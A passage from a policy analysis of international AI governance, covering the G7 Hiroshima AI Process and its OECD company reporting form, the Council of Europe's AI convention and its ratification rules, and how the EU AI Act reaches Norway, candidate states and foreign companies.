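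The reply is convincing about the order of work but doesn't explain the choice of what to measure. Hacking, fraud and help with weapons also need measuring, and the Network measured the first two under its old name. Perhaps ten governments could agree soonest on the least contentious kind of test. After Seoul, UK AISI said the members would next work on further best practices, particularly for agents. A guide to testing agents for fraud and hacking would answer much of the criticism, even under the Network's new name.

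## The Hiroshima AI Process: a G7 code with a wider group of supporting countries

The testing network has ten members and no formal tier of supporters. In the Hiroshima AI Process, by contrast, the G7 wrote a short code for AI developers, and 70 governments, counting the EU as one, now support it. But the code is for companies, so government support matters only if it changes what companies do. The main tool for that is a public form in which companies describe how they manage the risks of AI, and which customers, rivals and officials can read.

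### Who decides and who has duties

G7 leaders launched the process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. On 30 October they agreed the code and guiding principles, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group. The principles now cover everyone who designs, deploys or uses advanced AI. The code lists eleven actions for developers: find and reduce risks, watch for weaknesses after release, publish reports, share information, adopt risk-management policies, secure their systems, mark AI-made content, fund safety research, work on global challenges, support technical standards and safeguard data. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD members*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, describes the code as high-level principles rather than specific requirements. Two companies can therefore follow it in quite different ways.

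Two groups and a reporting form followed these texts. The Friends Group, which began in May 2024, is for governments that support the texts. The Partners' Community, which began in February 2025, is for companies and other organisations that help the Friends Group. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, runs the reporting form.

| Layer | What it can decide | What it must do |
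|---|---|---|
| G7 (seven countries and the EU) | The principles, the code and the questions on the form | Nothing enforceable |
| Friends Group (70 governments, including the G7) | Its own yearly plan of projects | Nothing |
| Partners' Community (52 organisations) | What help to offer | Nothing |
| OECD | Whether a report is eligible and complete, and whether to delist an organisation | Publish reports in full |
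| Reporting organisations | How much detail to give | Answer every question, attest that the answers are accurate, report every year |

The Friends Group was meant to do more than the table suggests. Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off* reported that Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, said at the launch event that the group's members would work with Japan to implement the principles and the code. But governments lead few of the projects in the group's 2026 action plan. Of the 20 contributors whose work the plan describes in detail, only a Singaporean agency and the Thai foreign ministry belong to governments outside the G7.

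Joining the process looks informal. Azerbaijan discussed taking part at a meeting with Japan's communications ministry in October 2026, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (*Азербайджан обсудил с Японией участие в "Хиросимском процессе по ИИ"*, 2026). The story mentions no condition that Azerbaijan would have to meet first.

Wider members also have little say when the G7 discusses the most serious risks. On 20 October 2026, its digital ministers held an online meeting on frontier AI security and the protection of young people online. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined only for the second topic, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). Kenya and Egypt belong to the Friends Group, but the G7 and the OECD discussed loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons without them.

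### Two and a half years of growth

| | Friends Group | Partners' Community | Published reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 49 | Not yet formed | None |
| October 2025 | 58 | 26 | 21 |
| March 2026 | 66 | 38 | 25 |
| August to November 2026 | 70 | 52 | 35 on a new form |

The October 2025 membership figures come from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), and the latest ones come from 春夏冬. The new members include large countries outside the rich world. The ministry's *広島AIプロセス等の国際・国内動向報告* (2026) reports that Indonesia, Malaysia and Egypt joined during 2025, and that the Philippines, Senegal and Peru had also joined by February 2026.

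Thirty-four of the 66 members attended the second in-person meeting, in Tokyo in March 2026, and nine sent ministers, according to the *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. That is a respectable turnout for a group with no dues or votes, but nearly half the members sent nobody to the meeting that produced the group's plan for the year.

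### What a company report contains

G7 ministers promised in March 2024 to find ways of monitoring whether companies applied the code, and asked the OECD to develop them. The OECD drafted a form and tested it that summer with 20 organisations from ten countries, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The trial began on 9 July according to the UK government, or 19 July according to the G7 ministers, and ended on 6 September. Participants wanted fewer repeated questions and clearer definitions, and some worried about what would happen to confidential information. The OECD opened the final version of the form on 7 February 2025.

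That first version had 39 questions in seven sections. The most detailed outside study of it is by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, published by the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The sections cover:

- how the organisation finds and evaluates risks;
- how it manages them and protects its information;
- what it publishes about its systems' abilities and limits;
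- who is responsible internally, and what happens after an incident;
- how users can tell that content comes from AI;
- what safety research it does or pays for;
- what it does for wider human interests.

Most of the questions were open-ended, with no limit on length. TELUS Digital, the digital-services arm of a Canadian telecoms company, published its answers in May 2025. The 43-page report was the second longest of the first 24, after Microsoft's at 60 pages. Yet the company marked several sections as not applicable, saying it does not deploy advanced AI systems. That may well be a fair answer, since much of the form suits a developer better than a service provider, but a customer reading the report cannot check this claim about the company's business.

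According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not assess the substance of the answers, so a company could pass this check while describing a safety team that does not exist.

The OECD can delist an organisation that gave false information or acted inconsistently with its report. OECD staff don't look for such cases, so the evidence would presumably have to come from a journalist, an employee or a customer.

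Even accurate answers can be uninformative. Bogen and colleagues found that many of the questions were in effect about whether an organisation did something, not how. On privacy, companies tended to reply that they had policies but said little about how they kept personal details out of training data or stopped users from extracting them. They described red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. A third relied heavily on links, sometimes instead of answering, and the linked pages can change after publication.

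The large model developers often gave the least detail, although they had the most to report. According to Bogen and colleagues, some of them relied on documents they had already published and were vague about how their policies worked in practice. Smaller firms had fewer documents to link to, so they wrote more direct answers, though some also used the form as advertising.

### Who has reported

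Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists the 13 companies that committed to completing the form at its launch. All 13 eventually published a report, the last being Amazon in October 2025. The OECD replaced the form in May 2026 and announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete the new version. It asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis. It published 31 reports together on 2 October and four more by the end of November. The table uses the OECD's public list.

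| Home country | First version, 2025 | Version 2.0, to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| United Kingdom, Italy | 0 | 0 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **25** | **35** |
| **Outside the seven G7 countries** | **5** | **5** |

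While the Friends Group added 21 members, the number of reports from outside the seven G7 countries stayed at five. Two of the latest five come from Romania and Luxembourg, both members of the EU, which takes part in the G7. At least 58 of the Friends Group's 69 countries have never had an organisation on the list. Organisations from Britain, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland took part in the 2024 pilot, but none from those countries has published a report since.

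The number of reports from France rose by as much as the total did. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and the OECD launched the new form in Paris at an event for the G7's technology businesses. Japan, which started the process and promotes it most actively, had the most reports in the first round. Companies seem to report when their own government or business associations ask them to. If so, the Friends Group could still help recruit companies, but its members outside the G7 would have to recruit some in their own countries.

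Organisations have kept their pledges less reliably this time. By the end of November, about 21 of the more than 50 organisations had reported. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that pledged in May but had not reported. Nine of the 25 organisations from the first round had gone more than a year without a new report, which is one of the OECD's grounds for delisting. The other 16 filled in a second, different form, so they presumably think reporting is worth the effort.

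The totals also mix very different organisations. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea has reported twice, as have Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, xAI and all the Chinese developers are missing from both rounds. A report from a French transport operator such as RATP is useful if the worry is fraud or poor privacy, because it may describe a system that many people use. But the missing developers matter far more than ten extra reports from France if the worry is that one careless developer could cause a disaster.

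### What the Brookings authors found and proposed

Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 reports, interviewed people who had designed or used the form, and collected 110 survey responses. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey probably overstates how well known the form is. About half of the respondents were familiar with the form but not in detail.

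Their main criticism is that readers could not easily compare the reports. Thirteen organisations wrote about the whole company, one mostly about a specific model, and ten mixed the two. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers (organisations that put AI to use). A hospital choosing between two suppliers might find that one describes its company-wide ethics committee and the other describes how it tested a particular model. Even if both reports are honest, the hospital can't tell from them which product is safer.

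This weakens the incentive to take part. A company with good practices gains a reputation from disclosure only if outsiders can tell it from a company with poor ones. But a company that suspects it would compare badly has a reason to keep the form vague. Researchers at the University of Tokyo met this reluctance when they interviewed 11 participants in the first round and suggested scoring or ranking the reports. Participants objected, according to Bogen and colleagues. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had advised on the form's design went on to complete it.

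The authors propose separate guidance for developers and deployers, a mix of fixed and open questions, some numbers, and examples of good answers. They also want organisations to state which parts of a report an outside auditor has checked, who did the work and what they found. Governments in the Friends Group could count a good report in a company's favour when they buy AI systems. (Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which had all filed reports, are donors to Brookings, and one of the authors had moved to Amazon by the time of publication. The criticisms don't read as if this softened them much, though the authors stop short of proposing compulsory checks.)

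Version 2.0 came four months later and partly met the first group of proposals. Model developers, application developers and deployers now get different questions, and the form covers AI agents. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, a French trade-press article, says the form also has more questions with fixed answers, and calls the first year's total of 25 reports modest. The new version should help small firms, which found the original difficult.

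The new form's fixed answers make reports easier to compare but can also hide differences. Two companies might tick the same box to show that outsiders test their models, even if one gave a laboratory a month and the other gave a contractor an afternoon. The second company loses nothing by ticking the box, because the OECD still does not check the substance of the answers.

The change of form also makes it harder to find out whether disclosure alters what companies do. The obvious test is to compare a company's reports over several years, but for the 16 companies that reported twice, a different answer in 2026 may simply reflect a different question. The Brookings survey asked companies whether completing the form had led them to change their policies. It describes internal benefits, such as finding gaps and settling who is responsible for what, but gives no count of the answers. The OECD's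 analysis of the first 20 reports found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, according to EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*. Since the analysis relied on what the companies wrote about themselves, it can't show that the form caused these improvements.

### What a country's support is worth

A sceptic would say that joining the Friends Group is uninformative, because a government gets an invitation to Tokyo and a place on a list that includes the G7 without making any promise it could be caught breaking. The figures above mostly support this view. If governments' support had prompted companies to report, the group's growth from 49 to 70 members should have produced some new reports from outside the G7, but there was no net increase.

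There is an important excuse for part of this. Companies in many supporting countries were not allowed to report. To be eligible, an organisation had to come from a member of the OECD or of the Global Partnership on AI, or from a country that adheres to the OECD's AI recommendation. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 Friends Group countries that met none of these conditions, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. (For three of the 13, all of them EU states, they thought membership of the EU might be enough.)

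Ministers from Malaysia and Cambodia gave the keynote speeches at the March 2026 meeting, and Laos and Indonesia also sent ministers. All four countries were on the list of 13, so four of the nine governments that sent ministers came from countries whose companies had no access to the process's main instrument two months earlier. No organisation from any of the 13 has reported under version 2.0. Opening the reporting form to all of them, as the Brookings paper suggests, would take few resources, and it is hard to see what the G7 would lose by it.

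The exclusion also complicates the proposal on government purchasing. If Kenya gave preference to suppliers with a published report, it would favour American and Japanese companies over Kenyan ones that could not file one. And if governments rewarded unverified reports, they would partly be rewarding companies for how well they write. The proposal makes more sense once every supporter's companies can report and an outsider has checked at least some of the answers.

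Defenders of the process have two better arguments than the membership count. First, a common form lets companies, buyers and officials in different countries compare practices, though this was largely untrue of the first version and is more plausible for the second. Second, a small state doesn't have to draft its own text. The World Economic Forum is a partner in the process, and its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents the process as an example of how cooperation can bridge gaps in capacity. The same passage expresses the hope that developing countries will help to set standards and not just adopt technology. A ready text does save work, but countries that join now are adopting a code whose content the G7 settled in 2023, which falls well short of helping to set it.

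The second argument would be much stronger if supporting governments had used the text. The nearest example outside the G7 is a joint effort by Singapore and Japan to map the code against ASEAN's AI guide. Under the Friends Group's 2026 plan, the two countries are to expand this mapping in an ASEAN working group that Singapore chairs. Thailand planned a workshop with the OECD, Britain and Japan to test a policy toolkit and align Southeast Asian views with the process. Inside the G7, Canada has produced a toolkit that helps small firms adopt AI on the basis of the process. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications includes Canada's toolkit in its guide for companies that want to report.

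These are steps towards a written rule, the second stage of diffusion, but neither a mapping nor a toolkit is binding. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, by contrast, is backed by law. Training may be the more lasting benefit for poorer members. The World Bank announced an AI academy for developing countries at the March meeting, and officials who take its courses would be better able to judge a company's report, whoever wrote the reporting form.

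The G7's interest in the process has varied. The texts its leaders issued at their June 2026 summit did not mention it, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, although the OECD had launched the new reporting form only weeks before. In October the chair of the digital ministers' meeting listed the form, the testing network and the formal standards bodies among existing work that could help the G7 coordinate on frontier AI. The form and the network could complement each other well. The network's members know how to test models, but companies have no duty to let them. The form collects companies' statements about their testing, which the OECD does not check. An institute could try to reproduce one claim from each large developer's report, which would supply some of the missing evidence, though it would need the developer's consent.

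Some of the process's partners think voluntary reporting is not enough. In June 2025 CAIDP praised the first company reports as a real step towards accountability, but in the same statement it urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law. Its first recommendation was that governments ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty that binds the states that join it.

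## The Council of Europe's AI convention: a treaty open to states outside Europe

Few governments have yet taken the step that CAIDP recommended. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature on 5 September 2024. By late October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force. Until then, signatories have only a general duty not to defeat its purpose, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on the delay.

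The treaty's full name is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, and parties must keep AI consistent with all three. In the accompanying explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) describes the treaty as a way to apply each party's existing obligations to AI, and the treaty creates no new human rights.

### Who negotiated it and who can join

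All 46 Council of Europe member states had a vote in the committee that negotiated the treaty. Eleven other states took part as observers: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. The European Commission negotiated for the EU, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based partly on interviews with participants, reports that the Commission and the United States dominated the talks. The United States therefore seems to have had more influence than most of the member states, even though it had no vote. Companies and campaigners were not in the group that drafted the text and had little time to comment on each version.

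The text that the Council of Europe (2024) adopted gives different states different ways in:

| Group | How to join | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 EU members | Through the EU, or individually | EU ratified; none signed individually |
| 19 other Council members | Sign and ratify | 15 signed, none ratified |
| 11 observers from the negotiations | Sign and ratify | 5 signed, none ratified |
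| All other states | By invitation, once the treaty is in force | Cannot join yet |

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, at a meeting of Council of Europe ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). A month later Albania became the latest signatory, and the Council of Europe (2026) put the total at 21, which matches the Dutch list. The five observers that have signed are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The four Council of Europe members outside the EU that have not signed are Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye.

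The last row of the table covers 137 of the UN's 193 members, including China, India, Brazil and Kenya. Once the treaty is in force, the Council's Committee of Ministers can invite any of these states to accede, but only if every existing party agrees. Any party can therefore veto a newcomer for any reason, and the text sets no conditions that would guarantee admission. Kenya faced neither obstacle when it joined the testing network and the Hiroshima Friends Group.

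At least three of the five ratifications must come from member states of the Council. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, so four more signatories must ratify. If EU states keep leaving the treaty to the EU, at least three of those four must come from the 15 other Council members that have signed. The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts once these conditions are met. For example, if the fifth ratification met them on 10 January 2027, the treaty would take effect on 1 May.

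The parties would then meet in a Conference of the Parties, which could discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the treaty, propose changes and help settle disputes. Each party would report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it had done about AI in government and business. The Conference could not punish a party for doing too little. Most of the checking would happen domestically, because each party must have an independent body with enough powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. A party can give this job to an existing body, but it must still reach the third stage of diffusion, a working institution, which the Hiroshima code doesn't require of any government.

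A party from outside the Council would sit in the Conference and help to pay for it. It could also block any amendment, since an amendment takes effect only after all parties accept it. But the Committee of Ministers has to approve the amendment first, and only Council members sit on that committee. Serbia would therefore have a vote at that stage even though it hasn't signed the convention, while Japan would have none even if it ratified.

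### Choosing how to cover companies

Parties must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For all other companies, each party must address the risks and impacts of AI in keeping with the treaty's purpose, either by applying the treaty's main chapters to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration at any time.

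This clause settled one of the most contentious issues in the negotiations. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default and let governments exempt them. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the UK, wanted to leave companies out unless a government chose to include them. Hoxtell reports that American negotiators could accept binding rules only on government use of AI, because Congress had not agreed on rules for companies. The Commission did succeed in making the declaration compulsory.

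Hoxtell treats the outcome as a win for the American model. That's mostly fair, although a government that leaves companies outside the main chapters still has a duty to deal with the risks they create. That duty is weak because the government largely decides for itself what is appropriate.

Only three signatories had made a declaration by October 2026. Norway will apply the main chapters to companies, Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, and the EU will apply the main chapters through its AI Act.

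Suppose Norway and Ukraine have both ratified, and a bank in each country uses the same AI system to reject loan applicants. (The explanatory report gives creditworthiness decisions as an example of a use that could affect rights.) If the system could significantly affect human rights, Norway must ensure that somebody documents it and that rejected applicants can learn enough to contest the decision and can complain to an authority. Ukraine has no specific duty to ensure any of this. It might pass an equally strict law or issue guidance to banks. If a public agency used the system to decide on welfare payments instead, both countries would have the same duties.

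This lets a single treaty text hold some parties to lighter terms than others. It is close to what Gilligan recommended, since Ukraine's lighter terms do not reduce Norway's obligations. But the two countries may differ less in practice than their declarations suggest. Parties can "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government can rely on laws it already has. Under the Council of Europe's explanatory report, guidance, circulars and other non-binding measures also count, and Norway could use these too.

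Federal countries can also reserve the right to fit their obligations to the division of powers between the central government and their states or provinces, as long as the treaty binds the central government. The central government must then tell the states or provinces which provisions fall to them and encourage them to act. If the United States ratified on these terms, the treaty would bind a federal agency, but a state police force might only be encouraged to follow it. The treaty allows no other reservations.

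### National security

Parties don't have to apply the treaty to AI activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence.

The two main negotiators, the United States and the European Commission, swapped sides on whether the treaty should cover national security. According to Hoxtell, the United States wanted it covered, partly so that governments that disrespect human rights, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on their security services. EU governments had insisted on keeping security out of the AI Act, so the Commission had no mandate to agree, and the United States gave way. Campaigners feared that governments would use the exemption as cover for abuses, but they obtained only the wording about international law.

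A police force could use the same face-recognition system to look for shoplifters and for spies. The treaty would apply to the search for shoplifters, but the government could exempt the search for spies, and the treaty provides no outside body to check which uses the government exempts. Under the same clause, a country with large intelligence services can exempt far more of its AI than Iceland or San Marino can.

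### Risk management in general, and frontier AI

Article 16 comes closest to a safety standard. Parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must take account of how severe and how likely each harm is, continue throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, parties must also require testing before a system's first use and after significant changes. Each party must consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium, though it can decide that none do. The article on reliability is weaker still, because parties need only promote reliability "as appropriate".

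The treaty has no rules specifically for frontier AI. It doesn't define a dangerous capability, require developers to protect their models from theft or give any AI safety institute the right to test a model. A government could use Article 16 to make developers test whether their models could help with weapons or lead to a loss of control, since a disaster of either kind would violate human rights on a huge scale. But the article doesn't oblige it to look for those dangers in particular, and the government can choose other measures for private developers.

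The treaty also leaves out research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This matters for frontier AI because somebody could steal a model before its release, or the model could cause damage during a test. The exception might cover the damaging test, but the theft would probably fall outside the treaty. Campaigners had asked for duties from the earliest stages of research, and Hoxtell reports that officials resisted for fear of stifling innovation. The parties must still exchange information, as appropriate, about significant risks from research. If they took this duty seriously, it could be the treaty's most useful contribution on frontier AI.

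The explanatory report lists the Hiroshima principles and code, which cover advanced AI models, among the texts the drafters took into account, and the Bletchley Declaration, from Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, among those that inspired them. But Article 16, unlike the code, does not call for outside testers. The drafters borrowed much more clearly from the OECD, taking their definition of an AI system from a text it had adopted in November 2023.

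### HUDERIA, the Council's assessment method

Article 16 leaves governments to work out how to assess a system. To help them, the committee that negotiated the treaty published a method in November 2024 called HUDERIA, which assesses a system's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has four parts, illustrated below with the example of a city that wants software to flag suspicious benefit claims.

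1. *Context-based risk analysis.* Staff gather information on what the software is for, how its makers built it and where the city will use it. They use this to decide whether the risks to rights justify a full assessment.
2. *Stakeholder engagement.* They work out who could be affected, such as disabled claimants whose records look unusual, and consult them.
3. *Risk and impact assessment.* For each possible harm, they judge how serious it would be, how many people it would affect, whether anyone could reverse it and how likely it is. A wrongly stopped payment may be easy to restore, but an eviction that follows from it is not.
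4. *Mitigation plan.* They decide how to avoid or reduce each harm, and how to put things right for people it still reaches. The city might have a caseworker check every flag before stopping any money.

Staff then repeat the work when the software or its use changes. The method suits a system with a known purpose and identifiable users. It is less suited to a general-purpose model, because the assessor would have to guess most of the uses and the method includes no tests of what a model can do.

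It is unclear whether any government has used HUDERIA on a real system. The treaty does not require governments to use it, and none of the three declarations mentions it. A party could describe how it used the method in its report to the Conference, but no reports are due until the treaty is in force.

### The cybercrime precedent

The Council has opened a European treaty to states outside Europe before. Its Budapest Convention of 2001 requires parties to criminalize hacking, computer fraud and similar acts, give police powers to secure electronic evidence, and help one another with investigations. It had around 80 parties by 2025, more than 30 of them from outside the Council.

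The Budapest Convention also started slowly. It needed the same number and mix of ratifications as the AI treaty, and it entered into force in July 2004, more than two and a half years after it opened for signature. A two-year delay is therefore not in itself a sign of failure, though after 25 months the Budapest Convention had four ratifications and the AI treaty had one.

The formal procedure for new members is nearly the same too. The Committee of Ministers invites them, with the consent of every party. In practice, a government that wants an invitation is expected to show that it has a law, or at least a draft, that would carry out the convention. The parties to the AI treaty could use their veto to ask for the same.

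The Council also runs a cybercrime office in Bucharest that helps governments draft laws and trains police, prosecutors and judges, including in countries that have not joined. The EU funds much of this work.

The Council's surveys of cybercrime law suggest that its cybercrime convention influenced countries that had not joined it. They found that about 70 countries had criminal offences broadly in line with the convention in 2013, and more than 100 by early 2020, when it had only about 65 parties. At least 35 countries must have had matching offences without being parties. Some may have copied the text or had help from the Council's cybercrime office in Bucharest, while others may have followed regional model laws or reacted to the same crimes. The surveys compare written laws, so they are much better evidence of legislation than of changed practice, and the Council also has an interest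 in promoting the treaty.

The cybercrime treaty becomes more useful with each new party, an advantage that would be hard to copy. Police in Ghana, for example, can use it to request evidence held in the United States. A party to the AI treaty gets a seat at a conference, some shared information and a better reputation, but no easier access to a market and no right to see anybody's models.

Opening a treaty to outsiders doesn't always satisfy them. Russia never signed the Budapest Convention and instead pushed for a UN treaty on cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. States that had no part in writing the AI treaty could also push for a UN treaty on AI.

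### Did flexibility empty the treaty?

Campaign groups such as AlgorithmWatch, Access Now and ECNL wanted enforceable rights, independent oversight and outright bans on some uses of AI. They argued that most of the danger to rights comes from how companies design and use AI, so a treaty that made covering companies optional would be largely symbolic. A committee of the Council's parliamentary assembly, with Ævarsdóttir as rapporteur, considered the criticisms of the draft and proposed improvements. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh has since described the treaty as "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio. He means that it is binding in form but has so far worked mainly as a signal, and that governments can get credit for signing without immediately changing their own laws.

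The negotiators answer that a stricter text would have lost the countries it most needed. The United States made clear that it could sign only if covering companies was optional. Many EU governments also preferred a broad treaty to an ambitious one with few members, and they could concede this easily because the AI Act would bind their companies either way. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, likewise attributes the treaty's coverage of public and private actors to the setting in which governments negotiated it.

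The negotiators were probably right that flexibility would attract signatures. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan all signed, and might well not have if the treaty had covered companies by default. But none of the four has ratified it, so they have only endorsed it so far. Six of the eleven observers have not signed, even with this flexibility. The only ratification has come from the EU, which had argued for covering companies and says it will carry out the treaty through a law it already has.

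The critics are more persuasive when they object to the weak wording of the main chapters. Once each party could choose how to treat companies, the negotiators had less need to soften the rules. They could have written a firm testing requirement for government systems and for companies in countries, like Norway, that chose to cover them. Instead, "where appropriate" applies to every party, so even the strictest members got a weaker text. The United States was willing to accept binding rules on its own agencies, at least under the Biden administration, so a firmer standard for the public sector may have been possible.

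Flexibility could still help states ratify the treaty. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister particularly welcomed the freedom to adapt measures to the country's institutions, according to the Macedonian news site Meta.mk. The government planned to analyse what the treaty would require before ratifying it.

Switzerland has gone further. Its government decided in February 2025 to ratify the treaty and is drafting a law to carry it out, with rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications expects to consult the public on the draft in spring 2027, and non-binding measures will accompany the law. The Swiss want to keep most of the changes sector-specific, so this will not be a general AI law. It would still be a law drafted because of the treaty, in a country that the EU's AI Act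 does not bind.

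## The EU AI Act: how its rules reach associated states, candidates and outsiders

Switzerland may take years to pass its law, but a Swiss company that sells AI in the EU has to follow the EU's AI Act in the meantime. The Act, adopted in June 2024, covers companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. It also covers a foreign company whose system runs abroad if people in the EU use the output. The EU can enforce these rules by shutting a company out of a market of about 450 million people, a power that the testing network, the G7 code and the Council of Europe's treaty all lack.

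The core group is the 27 member states, which adopt the law with the European Parliament on a proposal from the Commission, the EU's executive. Other countries have quite different ties to the law.

| Group | How the Act reaches it | Say over the text | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 EU members | Directly, as law | Votes | Partly in application |
| Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein | Joint decision with the EU, then national law | Comments, no vote | Not yet adopted |
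| Nine candidate countries | Must adopt EU law before joining | None | No fixed date |
| Partners with recognition agreements | Their laboratories could certify to EU rules | None | No agreement appears to cover AI |
| Everyone else | Company by company, at the point of sale | None | Same dates as for EU companies |

### Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein

These three countries belong to the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA) but are not EU members. New market laws reach them when a joint committee of the three countries and the EU decides to add each law to the EEA Agreement, according to the Norwegian government's *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June*. They adopt each law unchanged, except for adaptations the committee agrees on.

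A December 2024 ministry note in Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens* explains why the AI Act needs adaptations to fit the EEA Agreement. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, and Norway would have to settle how an EU body can exercise that power over Norwegian companies. Policing and border control fall outside the Agreement, so the Act's rules on police use of facial recognition may not apply in Norway with the rest of the Act. Norway's parliament must also consent to the Act's incorporation into the Agreement.

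Norway first planned to have its AI law in force from late summer 2026, according to the Norwegian government's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway*. Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026) reports that the government now hopes to present a bill in spring 2027, but that this depends on talks with the EU. The Act was still not in the EEA Agreement on 12 November 2026, according to a later ministry note in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026). Liechtenstein is also waiting, according to Lex Mundi's *AI Legislative Guide*.

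Delays like this are normal. In its progress report, the EEA Joint Committee (2026) counted 595 EU legal acts awaiting incorporation on 8 April. It had only recently incorporated the Data Governance Act, a data-sharing law the EU adopted in May 2022, after about three and a half years. At that pace, it would incorporate the AI Act around the end of 2027.

CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Norway* names the communications authority, Nkom, as Norway's chosen supervisor, although the law it will enforce is not yet in place. The Act already applies to Norwegian companies that export AI services to the EU. Since August 2026, for example, a Norwegian company with a chatbot in Sweden has had to make sure that Swedish users know they are talking to a machine, though the Act gives it no such duty towards its Norwegian users.

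Teige (2026), in *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway*, points out that Norway had no vote when the EU amended the Act this year. It does vote on the technical standards that fill in the details, through Standard Norge and the electrotechnical committee NEK, which are full members of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC respectively. Few Norwegian companies seem interested. In June 2026 Standard Norge publicly appealed for their views on a consultation about AI in Europe, and Røise (2026), in *Roper varsko om viktig høring*, described the country's technology sector as quiet.

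### Candidates for membership

Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Serbia, Türkiye and Ukraine are candidates for EU membership. Each must adopt all EU law and be able to apply it by the day it joins, except where it negotiates extra time. The Commission reports on their progress every year. This is the soft form of pressure that Simmons and colleagues describe, and the reward, membership, is much larger than anything the other AI arrangements offer.

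The weakness is timing, because no candidate has a separate deadline for the AI Act, and a government that expects to join in ten years has little reason to hurry to adopt a law that the EU has just amended. Ukraine's digital ministry decided in 2023 to start with voluntary tools for companies and leave a law modelled on the Act for later. Accession talks with Türkiye have been stalled for years, although its customs union with the EU separately obliges it to align its product rules.

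Experience from earlier enlargements suggests that new members will find it easier to adopt the EU's AI rules than to put them into practice. Falkner and Treib (2008), in *Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?*, studied how Czechia, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia handled three EU labour and equality laws after joining. All four had written the rules into national law fairly well, but courts, inspectorates and unions were often too weak to make employers follow them. Enforcing an AI law takes scarcer skills than enforcing a working-time law, so a new member might have the law for years before anyone there could inspect a complicated AI system.

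### How one system gets its CE marking

Take a South Korean company that makes software for ranking job applicants and wants to sell it to a Spanish supermarket chain in 2028. The Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, and the company has to go through these steps:

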